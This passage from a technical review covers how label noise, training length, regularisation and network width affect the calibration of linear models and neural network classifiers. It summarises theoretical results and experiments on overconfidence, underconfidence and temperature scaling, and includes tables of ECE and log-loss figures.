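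The exact gap depends only on the lengths of the two weight vectors and the angle θ between them:

$$p - \mathbb E_Z\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert w_*\rVert}{\lVert \hat w\rVert}\cos\theta\;\sigma^{-1}(p) + \lVert w_*\rVert \sin\theta\; Z\right)$$

Here Z is a standard normal variable. The first term in the brackets is the average true logit of inputs with confidence p, and the second is the spread around that average.

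Bai and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with d = 100 parameters and n between 400 and 10,000 examples, so d/n ran from 0.25 down to 0.01. The model was overconfident at every ratio, and more so when there were fewer examples per parameter. The predicted curves nearly matched the simulated ones.

They also fitted logistic regression to the first five classes of CIFAR-10, which have 25,000 training images. They used both the true labels and artificial labels drawn at random from the fitted model's probabilities, so that a logistic model was correct for the artificial labels. The refitted model was overconfident on both sets, and more so on the artificial one, so the overconfidence cannot come only from using the wrong model. But the model had 15,360 weights (3,072 for each class), which left only about 1.6 images per weight and made the test much less favourable to the model than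 the conditions of the theorem.

### A curve that produces underconfidence

The sign of the gap also depends on the shape of the function that turns logits into probabilities. The sigmoid is concave for positive logits, meaning it flattens as it rises. The average probability over the spread of true logits is therefore lower than the probability at the average logit, which adds to the overconfidence. Bai and colleagues prove that, for small d/n, a correctly specified model is overconfident at any p above 0.5 where its curve is concave.

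A convex curve has the opposite effect, and they construct one that is convex for small positive logits:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac12 + \frac{z - \sin z}{4\pi} \quad \text{for } |z| \le 2\pi$$

Beyond that range the curve is 0 or 1. When the data and the model both use this curve, the fitted model is underconfident, but in the simulations only for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51. No curve can produce underconfidence at every level, because a curve that levels off at 1 must be concave somewhere.

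### Label noise and separable data

*Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) adds an adjustable noise level, τ. The label is the sign of $w_*^\top x + \tau\xi$, where ξ is a standard normal variable. If one treats the sign of $w_*^\top x$ as the clean label, τ sets the rate of label noise, with 3% of labels wrong at τ = 0.1, 15% at 0.5 and 35% at 2. Most errors are close to the boundary between the classes.

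Let $q = \lVert\hat w\rVert^2/d$ and $m = \hat w^\top w_*/d$, and let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution. The gap at confidence p on the noisy labels is

$$p - \Phi\!\left(\frac{(m/q)\,\sigma^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{1 - m^2/q + \tau^2}}\right)$$

The term $1 - m^2/q$ is zero when the fitted weights point in exactly the right direction. Noisier labels and a larger error in the weights' direction both increase the denominator, which lowers accuracy at a given confidence.

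Leaving out τ² gives the gap on clean labels instead. With ten examples per parameter and τ = 0.5, the unregularised model has an error of 17.4% on noisy labels, which determines how close its weights are to the right direction. If one rescales its logits so that predictions made with 0.75 confidence are right 75% of the time on noisy labels, the same predictions are right about 91% of the time on clean labels.

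At τ = 2, Clarté and colleagues find a sharp change at about 2.4 examples per parameter. With fewer examples than that, a linear model can fit every one of the very noisy labels, even when the examples outnumber the parameters. Without regularisation, its weights then grow without limit. Predictions with a confidence of 0.75 are right only half the time, but they become rare because nearly all inputs have a confidence close to 1.

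Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, study the logits of separable data under the classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points. Logistic regression approaches this classifier in direction. In one simulation, they drew 10,000 points with 4,000 features from two overlapping Gaussian clusters. The logits of new points in each class followed a normal distribution. The training logits followed the same distribution, except that every point that would have fallen short of the margin sat exactly on it. The training set therefore looked perfectly separated although the classes overlapped. In the rarer class, which made up 15% of the data, more than half of the training points were moved to the margin in this way.

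Even with unlimited data, the unregularised model of Clarté and colleagues doesn't become perfectly calibrated. At τ = 2 and p = 0.75, its calibration gap levels off at about 0.001, because their labels follow a normal curve while the model uses a sigmoid. They expect some such mismatch in real data.

The Bayes-optimal classifier averages the predictions of all possible weight vectors, weighted by how probable each one is given the training data. Clarté and colleagues prove that it is calibrated at every confidence, for any number of examples per parameter. In the example above, its error is 17.3%, compared with 17.4% for logistic regression. The overconfidence of logistic regression thus comes from treating one fitted weight vector as exact. However, computing the Bayes-optimal predictions requires knowing how the labels arise, including the noise level.

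### Regularisation can overshoot

Regularisation in these models is weight decay, with a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$. Clarté and colleagues find that the linear model goes from overconfident to underconfident as $\lambda$ increases.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, give a simple condition for the crossing point. Their data form two Gaussian clusters of equal size, one per class, with the same covariance matrix Σ. They compare two numbers:

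$$\text{confidence level} = \lVert w\rVert_\Sigma, \qquad \text{expertise level} = a_w = \frac{w^\top \Sigma\, w_*}{\lVert w\rVert_\Sigma}$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_\Sigma = \sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$. The expertise level depends only on the direction of the weights, and it determines the error rate, $\Phi(-a_w/2)$. The model is calibrated exactly when the two levels are equal.

For example, a model with an expertise level of 2 has an error rate of 16%, whatever the length of its weight vector. For inputs where its predictions are right 88% of the time, the model gives those predictions a probability of 0.98 if its confidence level is 4, 0.88 if it is 2, and 0.73 if it is 1.

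Changing λ affects both the length and the direction of the weights. The λ with the lowest error gives the best direction, but the resulting length may not be right for calibration. Berta and colleagues calculate calibration loss and refinement loss as λ varies and find that the two are usually lowest at different values. In one case, with half as many features as training examples, choosing λ for refinement and then rescaling the logits lowers cross-entropy by 2% compared with choosing λ for cross-entropy alone. In other settings, the reduction reaches 25%.

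In practice, people choose λ by testing values on held-out data. Clarté and colleagues compare the λ that minimises classification error with the λ that minimises cross-entropy. The two give nearly the same accuracy, but minimising cross-entropy usually leads to less overconfidence, and to slight underconfidence when data are scarce. With more data and more label noise, it can instead lead to more overconfidence than minimising classification error, so neither choice guarantees calibration.

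### More parameters with the same data

In the linear models so far, d is both the number of input features and the number of parameters, so the d/n law doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of high-dimensional data. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, separate the two with a random-features model, a two-layer network with p hidden units whose first layer keeps its random initial weights. Training adjusts only the p weights of the last layer, so one can increase the number of trained parameters without changing n or d.

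The training data had twice as many examples as input features, and labels so noisy that even the best possible classifier had an error of 33%. With almost no regularisation, the gap at a confidence of 0.75 rose with p to a maximum of 0.25 at the interpolation threshold, where the model could just fit every training label. Beyond the threshold, larger models were better calibrated, though still overconfident. This resembles double descent, in which test error rises up to the interpolation threshold and then falls again.

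The improvement requires some regularisation, however weak. As the penalty approaches zero, the gap at 0.75 would return to 0.25 at every size beyond the threshold.

Choosing λ for the lowest error removed the peak in test error but not in the calibration curve, and the model stayed overconfident at every size. When λ minimised cross-entropy instead, calibration was better, and the model went from overconfident to underconfident as p grew. When Clarté and colleagues repeated the calculation without the added label noise and with ten examples per input feature, the peak in the calibration curves disappeared. Both conditions changed at once, so the comparison does not show how much of the peak was due to noise.

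### Correcting the length after training

Temperature scaling changes the length of the weights but not their direction. In the two-cluster model of Berta and colleagues, it can therefore remove the calibration error entirely without affecting accuracy. Clusters of unequal size also require adding a constant to the logit. In the random-features model, temperature scaling reduced the gap at 0.75 to about 0.1 percentage points and removed the peak at the interpolation threshold. Choosing λ for the lowest error and then rescaling gave the best accuracy and very good calibration.

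This even works when parameters outnumber examples. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, start from the angle θ between the fitted and true weights, which they show how to estimate from data. With the true weights scaled to length 1 and inputs of covariance Σ, their predictor is

$$\mathbb E_Z\,\sigma\!\left(\cos\theta\,\frac{\hat w^\top x}{\lVert\hat w\rVert_\Sigma} + \sin\theta\,Z\right)$$

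The formula mixes in more noise as the angle between the fitted weights and the true ones grows. If they are at right angles, every input gets the same probability. Li and Sur prove that this predictor is calibrated in the limit and that no other function of the fitted logit comes closer to the true probabilities.

Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another, also provably converges to the same predictor as the held-out set grows. The proof requires label probabilities that follow a cumulative normal curve, which a sigmoid closely approximates. In a simulation with sigmoid labels, 1,000 training examples and 2,000 parameters, the Platt-scaled predictions approached the calibrated ones, as expected.

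These guarantees are for two classes and roughly Gaussian logits, so they don't contradict the failure that Chidambaram and Ge found with many overlapping classes. They also assume enough held-out data. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, point out that if the model makes no errors on the held-out set, cross-entropy keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero. A model can avoid errors on a small held-out set by luck, and temperature scaling then makes it more overconfident.

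### What size adds

Logistic regression is overconfident even with 100 examples per parameter, so a model can be overconfident without having too many parameters. When a model does have too many, regularisation or rescaling can prevent overconfidence. Mattei and Loureiro conclude from such results that the source of overconfidence in overparameterised models is more complex than overfitting alone.

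But with 100 examples per parameter and true weights of length 1, the gap between confidence and accuracy at a confidence of 0.75 is only one or two percentage points. Models with enough parameters to fit every noisy label can have much larger gaps, because only regularisation or early stopping limits their logits. Bai and colleagues describe such models as clearly overconfident unless the labels are almost deterministic. Their theorem concerns a second, weaker cause of overconfidence that does not require memorisation.

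### What the exact models leave out

None of these models learns its own features, whereas real networks adjust all their layers during training. Clarté and colleagues name the lack of feature learning as a main limitation of their analysis. The results are most relevant to the last layer of a network whose other layers are fixed. Lyu and colleagues found the predicted pattern of logits when they trained only a last layer, using image features from ResNet-18 and film-review features from the language model BERT. That supports the theory for fixed features, but showing how features change when a whole network memorises wrong labels requires experiments on fully trained networks, including networks of different widths.

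The label noise is also not symmetric. With two classes and symmetric noise that flips each label with probability 0.2, the probability of a noisy label given the input never exceeds 0.8. A logistic model's confidence approaches 1 far from the boundary, so it is overconfident about noisy labels there, even with unlimited data.

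## Experiments that train networks until they fit the noise

Chidambaram and Ge tested what happens when a whole network, including its features, memorises wrong labels, which exact formulas cannot show. They trained image networks until they fitted every label, varying only the share of labels that were wrong.

### Wrong labels at a known rate

They used ResNeXt-50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. To add noise, they matched each class at random with another class and gave a chosen share of its training images the other class's label. The test labels stayed clean. Each network trained for 200 epochs without weight decay or other regularisation. A tenth of the data was held out for temperature scaling, and each setting had five runs from different random starting weights. The average ECE with 15 bins, in percentage points, was:

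| Dataset | Noise | Ordinary training | With temperature scaling | Mixup | Mixup with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 23.2 | 22.6 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 36.4 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 8.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 56.4 | 55.4 | 17.6 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 45.5 | 43.7 | 8.1 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25% | 51.2 | 48.9 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 61.0 | 58.5 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
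| SVHN | 0% | 7.1 | 7.0 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| SVHN | 25% | 21.4 | 20.7 | 8.9 | 9.5 |
| SVHN | 50% | 48.8 | 48.0 | 13.1 | 12.0 |

With ordinary training, ECE rose with label noise on all three datasets. The effect is clearest on SVHN, where the network was fairly well calibrated without noise. On CIFAR-100, ECE was already 45.5 points without noise, because the network made many mistakes on new images and assigned high confidence to most of them. Raising the noise from 0% to 25% increased ECE by only 5.7 points, and the runs without noise had a standard deviation of 4.1 points.

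Most predictions had a confidence close to 1, so ECE was roughly 1 minus accuracy, the relation that Feng and colleagues derive for networks that have memorised their labels. This gives a rough estimate of how much of the noise the networks reproduced on new images. On SVHN, ECE without noise was 7.1 points, which implies an accuracy of about 93%. If the network had reproduced all of the 25% noise, its accuracy would have fallen to about 0.93 × 0.75 = 70%, and its ECE would have risen to about 30 points. If it had ignored the noise, ECE would have stayed at about 7 points. The measured ECE was 21.4 points, between these two values, as expected from tempered overfitting.

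The results at 50% noise are less informative about memorisation because the correct and wrong labels are equally common for every class. Even a network that learned only the most common label would be right about half the time. At 25%, the correct label is three times as common as the wrong one, so a network could in principle ignore the errors.

Chidambaram and Ge also checked how far the certainty extends around each training image. They sampled 500 random points at each of several distances from 1 to 10, where 10 was roughly the smallest distance to a training image of another class. The average gap between the correct class's logit and the next largest logit barely changed with distance, which supports their assumption that logits vary little near training points. But a step in a random direction mostly adds faint speckle to an image, while test images differ from training images in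 shape, colour and position, so this check does not show that the certainty carries over to test images.

A second reported error measure, described as ECE with equal-count bins, rises less steeply. At the three noise levels it was 27.1, 29.7 and 37.4 points on CIFAR-10, and 24.3, 21.7 and 28.8 on SVHN. These values don't fit the description. No binned ECE can be smaller than the signed gap, and with nearly all predictions close to certainty, the signed gap on CIFAR-10 at 50% noise should be close to the ECE of 56.4. An unweighted average over equal-width bins could produce such numbers, because it counts a nearly empty bin as much as the fullest one.

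### Why temperature scaling barely helped

Temperature scaling lowered ECE by at most 2.5 points. Chidambaram and Ge note that it worked much better for Guo and colleagues, and attribute the difference to regularisation, which earlier studies used and their own networks lacked. However, the log losses they report suggest a problem with the temperatures they fitted.

As the temperature rises without limit, every class's probability approaches 1/K and the log loss approaches log K, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 4.61 for 100. The best temperature can therefore never do worse than uniform guessing on the data used to fit it, and it should do about as well on similar test data. The log losses on the test sets were:

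| Dataset | Noise | Uniform guessing | Ordinary training | With temperature scaling | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 2.30 | 2.21 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 2.30 | 3.53 | 3.21 | 1.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 2.30 | 6.57 | 5.95 | 1.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 4.61 | 6.02 | 5.50 | 2.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25% | 4.61 | 6.97 | 6.38 | 2.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 4.61 | 8.78 | 8.02 | 3.54 |
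| SVHN | 0% | 2.30 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| SVHN | 25% | 2.30 | 1.84 | 1.68 | 0.86 |
| SVHN | 50% | 2.30 | 4.61 | 4.18 | 1.50 |

In six of the nine settings, the scaled network did worse than uniform guessing, so the fitted temperature must have been far too low. Scaling also reduced the log loss by about 9% for every dataset and noise level. A temperature of about 1.1 would have this effect if confident errors made up nearly all of the loss. Wrong labels in the held-out data cannot explain the low temperature, because they would have raised it.

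The experiment therefore does not show that temperature scaling fails on networks that have memorised label noise. In Penso's experiments with 20% noise in the training labels, temperature scaling with the correct noise matrix improved calibration on every dataset. Chidambaram and Ge's theorem about overlapping classes still holds because it concerns the best possible temperature, but these measurements are weak evidence for it.

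The same problem affects their test on artificial data. They drew 4,000 training points and 1,000 test points from two Gaussian clusters in 300 dimensions and varied the distance between the clusters. Nobody corrupted any labels, but the clusters overlapped, so the labels of many points were uncertain in both the training and the test set. The shift column gives the difference between the two cluster centres in each dimension, and the accuracy column follows from it:

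| Shift | Best possible accuracy | ECE, ordinary training with temperature scaling | ECE, mixup | ECE, mixing five points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 4.1 | 11.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.05 | 67% | 40.5 | 14.8 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 53% | 46.9 | 19.5 | 10.2 |

A classifier that is certain of every prediction would have an ECE of at least 33 points in the second row and 47 in the third, even with the highest possible accuracy. The networks were nearly this certain. Their scaled log losses in those rows were 3.73 and 4.30, while guessing 50% for both classes would have given 0.69. As on the images, temperature scaling had barely corrected them. The results show that a network can become almost completely certain about labels that are close to random.

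### Mixup

Mixup trains a network on weighted averages of pairs of examples, with their labels averaged in the same way. An image made of 60% of one picture and 40% of another has a target of 0.6 for the first label and 0.4 for the second. When the two labels differ, a probability of 1 no longer minimises the loss, so training pushes the network less strongly towards very large logits.

On the noisy image datasets, mixup reduced ECE by more than half in every setting. Some of the improvement in log loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 may come from better accuracy. On SVHN, however, ordinary training was more accurate than mixup and still had much higher ECE and log loss with noisy labels, so better accuracy cannot be the whole explanation.

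The benefit of mixup depends on how uncertain the labels are. Mixup had a higher ECE than ordinary training on SVHN without noise and on the well-separated Gaussian clusters. Mixing more points at once helped on the heavily overlapping clusters, but mixing four or more images at once made the image networks underconfident.

### High noise rates without complete memorisation

*Systematic Evaluation of Label Noise Effects on Accuracy and Calibration*, a 2025 preprint, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 0%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% label noise. At 60% class-dependent noise, accuracy fell to about 38.7% and ECE rose above 35%. With the same amount of symmetric noise, ECE was about 9% and the predictions were more uncertain. The abstract does not specify whether the test labels were clean.

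These networks' confidence on new images was probably not near 100%. A network with 38.7% accuracy and 100% confidence in every prediction would have an ECE of 61%. If the measured ECE was just above 35%, mean confidence was at most about 75%. Under symmetric noise, a network with 100% confidence in every prediction would need 91% accuracy to have an ECE of 9%, which is unlikely when 60% of the training labels are wrong.

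Class-dependent noise at this rate can also cause overconfidence without memorisation, because it can make a wrong class the most common label. A network that learns the general pattern then predicts that class, which is an error when tested against clean labels. With 60% symmetric noise, the correct label is still the most common, at 40%, compared with under 7% for each wrong class. Comparing the two kinds of noise therefore doesn't isolate the effect of fitting wrong labels.

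In *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), an AI system that designed, ran and wrote up its own study similarly concluded that label noise causes overconfidence and that class-dependent noise does more damage than symmetric noise. The study adds little to the evidence. Human researchers who checked the manuscript asked whether the experiments were systematic enough. The team submitted it to a workshop with two other papers, and only one of the others scored high enough for acceptance, according to Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*.

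More label noise does not always mean a higher ECE, and the noise rate alone does not determine whether a network ends up overconfident or underconfident. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.25 without noise, 0.32 at 10% noise and 0.28 at 20% for networks trained with cross-entropy. In the same study, a failed training run with another loss gave almost the same probability to every class and had an ECE of 0.0001. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, every run with noisy labels ended underconfident.

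### A ceiling on confidence in noisy labels

One can also detect overconfidence without test labels if the noise transition matrix is known. With 30% symmetric noise, for example, no noisy label can have a probability above 0.7, so a network that predicts a noisy label with probability 0.95 is overconfident.

Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, illustrated overconfidence from noisy labels using points from a mixture of three Gaussian clusters with known class probabilities. They trained a three-layer network with 32 hidden units per layer on clean labels and again on noisy ones. The network was clearly more overconfident when trained on noisy labels, and many of its predicted probabilities fell outside the limits set by the noise transition matrix.

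They show this in plots and do not compute ECE. The comparison also measures the second network against the noisy posterior, so it does not measure calibration on clean labels. Its advantage is that it uses the true probabilities, which are unknown for real photographs.

### Training length

In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) measured calibration throughout training and compared a fixed training set with a constant supply of new images. They used CIFAR-5m, a set of several million images produced by a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 and labelled by another large network. In the main experiments, they trained a small Vision Transformer to tell cars from trucks, using either the same 10,000 images for 100 epochs or a million different images once each. The network processed the same number of examples in both conditions, so the results differ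 only because of the repetition.

With the fixed set, calibration went through several stages:

1. By batch 608, the network still made many errors on test images but was well calibrated. Early in training, ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test data, even while the test error was above 20%.
2. By batch 992, it gave most predictions a probability of at least 0.9 and had started to become overconfident. Test error was still falling.
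3. By batch 4032, training error and training ECE were close to zero, and test ECE was close to test error.

With fresh images, test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05 throughout. The overconfidence therefore appears when the network goes over the same examples until it fits them, and the number of steps alone does not cause it. Carrell and colleagues call the network "overparameterized" when it trains on repeated examples and "underparameterized" when it trains on fresh ones, but its size is the same in both conditions.

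They also trained eight networks to the end on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images. Final test ECE rose almost in proportion to final test error, as one would expect if the networks gave every prediction a confidence near 100%. Experiments with ten classes and 25,000 images gave similar results.

Carrell and colleagues summarise the pattern with two observations. Training ECE is usually close to zero, and the difference between test and training ECE is no larger than the difference between test and training error:

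$$|\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}| \;\le\; |\text{test error} - \text{training error}|$$

The second is an empirical regularity that held throughout training for all the architectures the researchers tried, including ResNets, Vision Transformers and AlexNet. They write that it is not universally true.

None of these experiments added label noise. With noisy labels, confidence should still rise late in training, because a network that has fitted its labels has no training errors left to limit its confidence. If the wrong labels also cause more errors on new images, test ECE will end up higher. But the finding that a small gap between training and test error means good calibration holds only when the training and test labels are of the same kind.

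A network that learns the noisy posterior from training labels with 20% symmetric noise can classify every clean test example correctly with a confidence of only 0.8, as in the earlier example. Its test error and training ECE are then zero, and its training error and test ECE are both 20%. The inequality still holds, but the calibration error comes from underconfidence, which the test error doesn't reveal.

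Baygorrea and Gomes trained networks on MNIST with noisy labels. Clean test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, memorisation of the wrong labels began around epochs 10 to 12, and it was half complete by about epochs 18 to 23. At epoch 5, the networks predicted the correct label for 96% of the mislabelled training images at 20% noise and 83% at 80% noise. After 200 epochs, they had memorised 96% to 98% of the wrong labels, but none had reached 99.9% training accuracy, so training for a fixed number of epochs does not guarantee an exact fit.

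*Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports the same sequence for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise. At every noise rate, training accuracy on the noisy labels eventually approached 100%. Clean test accuracy improved at first, and its final value was lower at higher noise rates. Neither experiment reports ECE, but they show why calibration measurements at epochs 5 and 200 may describe very different networks. *ProSelfLC* (2022), which measured calibration, found that confidence was much lower than accuracy before networks began to fit symmetric noise.

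Longer training can improve accuracy even when some labels are wrong. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks of several widths with up to 10% random labels, using ten random seeds per setting. At the standard width, with 2.5% to 5% noise, test error fell, rose and fell again, and was lowest at the end of training. At 10% noise, the second fall did not reach the earlier minimum, so stopping early would have given a lower error. The study did not measure confidence. Confidence can keep growing while test error falls, so the epoch with the lowest error may not be the best calibrated.

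### Sharpness and margins

Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, looked for a property of training that changes together with calibration. They measured sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the parameter direction where it curves most. Their main experiments trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 200 units, on CIFAR-10 without added label noise. With ordinary gradient descent, training ECE and sharpness both rose, peaked at about the same time and then fell.

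They compared five ways of updating the parameters: full gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small batches, and the optimisers AdamW, Muon and SAM. SAM is designed to find solutions with low sharpness. The correlations between ECE and sharpness over the course of training were:

| Optimiser | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| SGD | 0.84 | 0.97 |
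| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |
| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On test data, the relationship between sharpness and ECE disappeared for AdamW and Muon. With Muon, training ECE fell almost to zero while test ECE stayed high. Sharpness is therefore not a reliable sign of overconfidence on new data. It also does not appear to cause poor training calibration, since SAM kept sharpness lower than ordinary gradient descent did, but its training ECE followed much the same path.

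Morosini and colleagues explain the connection through the margin, the logit of the labelled class minus the largest other logit:

$$m = z_y - \max_{j \ne y} z_j$$

Once the network fits every training label, all the training margins are positive, and training ECE is simply the average of 1 minus confidence. It then lies between two multiples of the same quantity:

$$\frac{1}{K}\,\overline{e^{-m}} \;\le\; \text{training ECE} \;\le\; (K-1)\,\overline{e^{-m}}$$

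The bar denotes an average over the training examples. As the margins grow, both limits approach zero. Sharpness also has a provable upper limit proportional to the same average, as long as the logits do not become too sensitive to the parameters. This explains why ECE and sharpness fall together late in training.

The formula shows why low training ECE is not reassuring when labels are noisy. The margin is computed from the recorded label, so a memorised wrong label with a large margin lowers training ECE just as a correct one does. On test data, the upper limit still holds but gives little information, because every misclassified example has a zero or negative margin and adds at least 1 to the sum being averaged. With ten classes and 20% errors, the limit is at least 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, although ECE can never exceed 1.

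### Network width

Noise and training length measurably affect calibration, but the effect of network size is less clear. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman varied width at fixed noise rates and measured test loss and accuracy. With enough noise, test loss fell as networks became wider but eventually rose again, a rise they call the "final ascent". The best network in these cases had an intermediate width.

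Their theoretical explanation uses regression with a random-features model, tested on clean targets. The expected loss has three parts:

- The squared bias, which is the error of the average prediction over many training sets, falls as width increases.
- The variance that would exist without noise rises and then falls.
- The variance due to noise keeps rising with width, and its size depends on the amount of noise relative to the number of training examples.

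With enough noise, the third part eventually outweighs the improvement in the other two. More data reduces the third part, and larger training sets weakened or removed the final ascent in the experiments.

The image experiments used ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With cross-entropy, 500 epochs and a typical amount of weight decay, the loss on CIFAR-10 rose again at large widths under 30% class-dependent noise, but not under 40% symmetric noise. Other experiments trained each network with squared error on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images. There, 20% symmetric noise was enough to cause this rise when weight decay was doubled. Stronger regularisation made the rise more pronounced because it lowered the loss most at intermediate widths.

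Xue and colleagues also reduced the number of trainable weights without changing the width, by fixing a random share of the weights at zero. On photographs of cars with label errors from web searches, the test loss was lowest when the network kept an intermediate share of its weights, both with about 30% wrong labels and with about 70%.

Other experiments found that larger networks did better. Liu and Lu trained networks of different sizes on modular arithmetic with noisy labels. Test error peaked near the size at which the network could just fit the training set, then fell as size increased further, whichever activation function or optimiser they used. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found a similar peak for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels. These findings are consistent with those of Xue and colleagues, who also saw test loss keep falling with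 width when the noise was low, the dataset large or the regularisation weak.

The studies also measured how sharply a network's outputs change as its input changes, which affects how far a memorised label influences predictions for nearby inputs. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* measured this sensitivity around training images. It peaked in networks just large enough to fit the labels, especially around mislabelled images. Xue and colleagues instead calculated an upper limit on sensitivity by multiplying together the largest stretching factor of each layer. In networks trained to tell dogs from airplanes, wider networks had a lower limit with clean labels but a higher one at 40% label noise. The two results can both be right, because an upper limit can rise while the actual sensitivity falls.

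None of these width experiments includes ECE measurements. Xue and colleagues' cross-entropy results reflect both accuracy and confidence, so a higher test loss could come from more errors, greater certainty about the same errors, or both. Their squared-error results are even less informative about calibration, because those networks were not trained to output probabilities.

Most studies that measure ECE at different widths use data without added noise. Guo and colleagues, for example, found that ECE grew with width. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023), width had only a modest effect on ECE for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet ECE rose from 3% to 8% as networks became wider. *ProSelfLC* measured calibration under three rates of symmetric noise in a small network, ShuffleNetV2, and a larger one, ResNet-18. Both networks showed the same general pattern, but they differ in design as well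 as size.

Experiments that vary only network width at a fixed noise rate and report ECE are hard to find, and class-averaged calibration curves from such experiments are even harder to find. The closest equivalent is a random-features calculation by Clarté and colleagues. Overconfidence peaked when the model was just able to fit its noisy labels, and was lower in larger models with some regularisation.

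When networks are almost certain of every prediction, their ECE is close to their error rate, so the missing curve of ECE against network size can be estimated from accuracy. If larger networks make fewer errors on new data, as in Liu and Lu's experiments, their ECE should fall with size, even though they have memorised just as many wrong labels. If noise makes the largest networks less accurate, their ECE should rise. Networks too small to fit the wrong labels need a separate measurement, because their remaining training errors keep their confidence below 1.

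## Experiments in which label noise makes networks underconfident

Label noise can also make a network underconfident on clean test labels. This may happen because training ends before the network has fitted the wrong labels, or because a temperature fitted on noisy labels lowers its confidence after training. Both may have happened in the clearest example, a study from November 2026.

### An encoder trained on labels from a language model

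In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Mohammed Khan and Aliyas Misri of Intel trained Laya, a text model with about 395 million parameters. Laya reads a message and a multiple-choice question, such as which department should handle a customer's complaint, and gives each possible answer a probability. A large language model wrote and labelled all 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test examples.

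Khan and Misri replaced 10%, 20% or 40% of the training labels with a different answer chosen at random. In another run, they replaced 20% of the labels with the wrong answer that Laya found most plausible after training on clean labels, which they call confusable-pair noise. They left the test labels alone and trained for four epochs in each case. In the table, mean confidence is the sum of the accuracy and the signed gap:

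| Training labels | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap (points) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 | 7.0% |
| 10% symmetric noise | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 | 6.4% |
| 20% symmetric noise | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 | 13.1% |
| 40% symmetric noise | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 | 24.4% |
| 20% confusable-pair noise | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 | 8.9% |

Noise lowered confidence much faster than accuracy. With 40% of the labels wrong, Laya was right 78% of the time but had a mean confidence of only 54%. Confusable-pair noise led to less underconfidence than symmetric noise at the same rate, but only because it lowered accuracy more. Mean confidence was almost the same in the two runs.

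Each noisy setting had only one run, but the four runs with clean labels had ECEs between 6.6% and 7.3%, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain changes of 11 to 31 points in the signed gap. Mistakes in the test labels are also too rare to explain these changes. A second language model gave a different label for 3.5% of the test examples, and counting an answer as right if it matches either model's label raises the accuracy of the clean runs only from 86.9% to 88.0%.

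### How ECE hides the change of sign

With 10% noise, the signed gap moved by 11 points, from overconfidence to underconfidence. ECE fell only from 7.0% to 6.4%, which on its own would suggest a slight improvement in calibration. If the gap changed linearly between these two noise rates, it would be zero at about 6% noise, and label noise would appear to have eliminated the overconfidence.

The two measures together show how much of the error lies in each direction. ECE is the sum of the contributions from overconfident and underconfident bins, and the signed gap is their difference, so

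$$\text{overconfident part} = \frac{\text{ECE} + \text{gap}}{2}, \qquad \text{underconfident part} = \frac{\text{ECE} - \text{gap}}{2}$$

With clean labels, overconfident bins contributed 6.8 points to the ECE and underconfident bins contributed 0.2. At 10% noise, overconfident bins contributed 0.9 points and underconfident bins 5.5. At 40%, almost all of the ECE came from underconfident bins.

### Wrong training labels or a wrong temperature

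Khan and Misri point out that their result has two possible causes, and no run separates them. The wrong labels affected both the training loss and temperature scaling. Laya's training program sets aside a tenth of the training examples, 281 in these runs, to fit its temperatures. In the noisy runs, these examples had the same share of wrong labels as the rest.

A temperature fitted on noisy labels can cause this much underconfidence by itself. When Penso added 20% noise only to the labels used for temperature scaling, the ECE on clean test labels was about 12 to 17 percentage points, compared with the encoder's signed gap of −12.3 points at the same noise rate.

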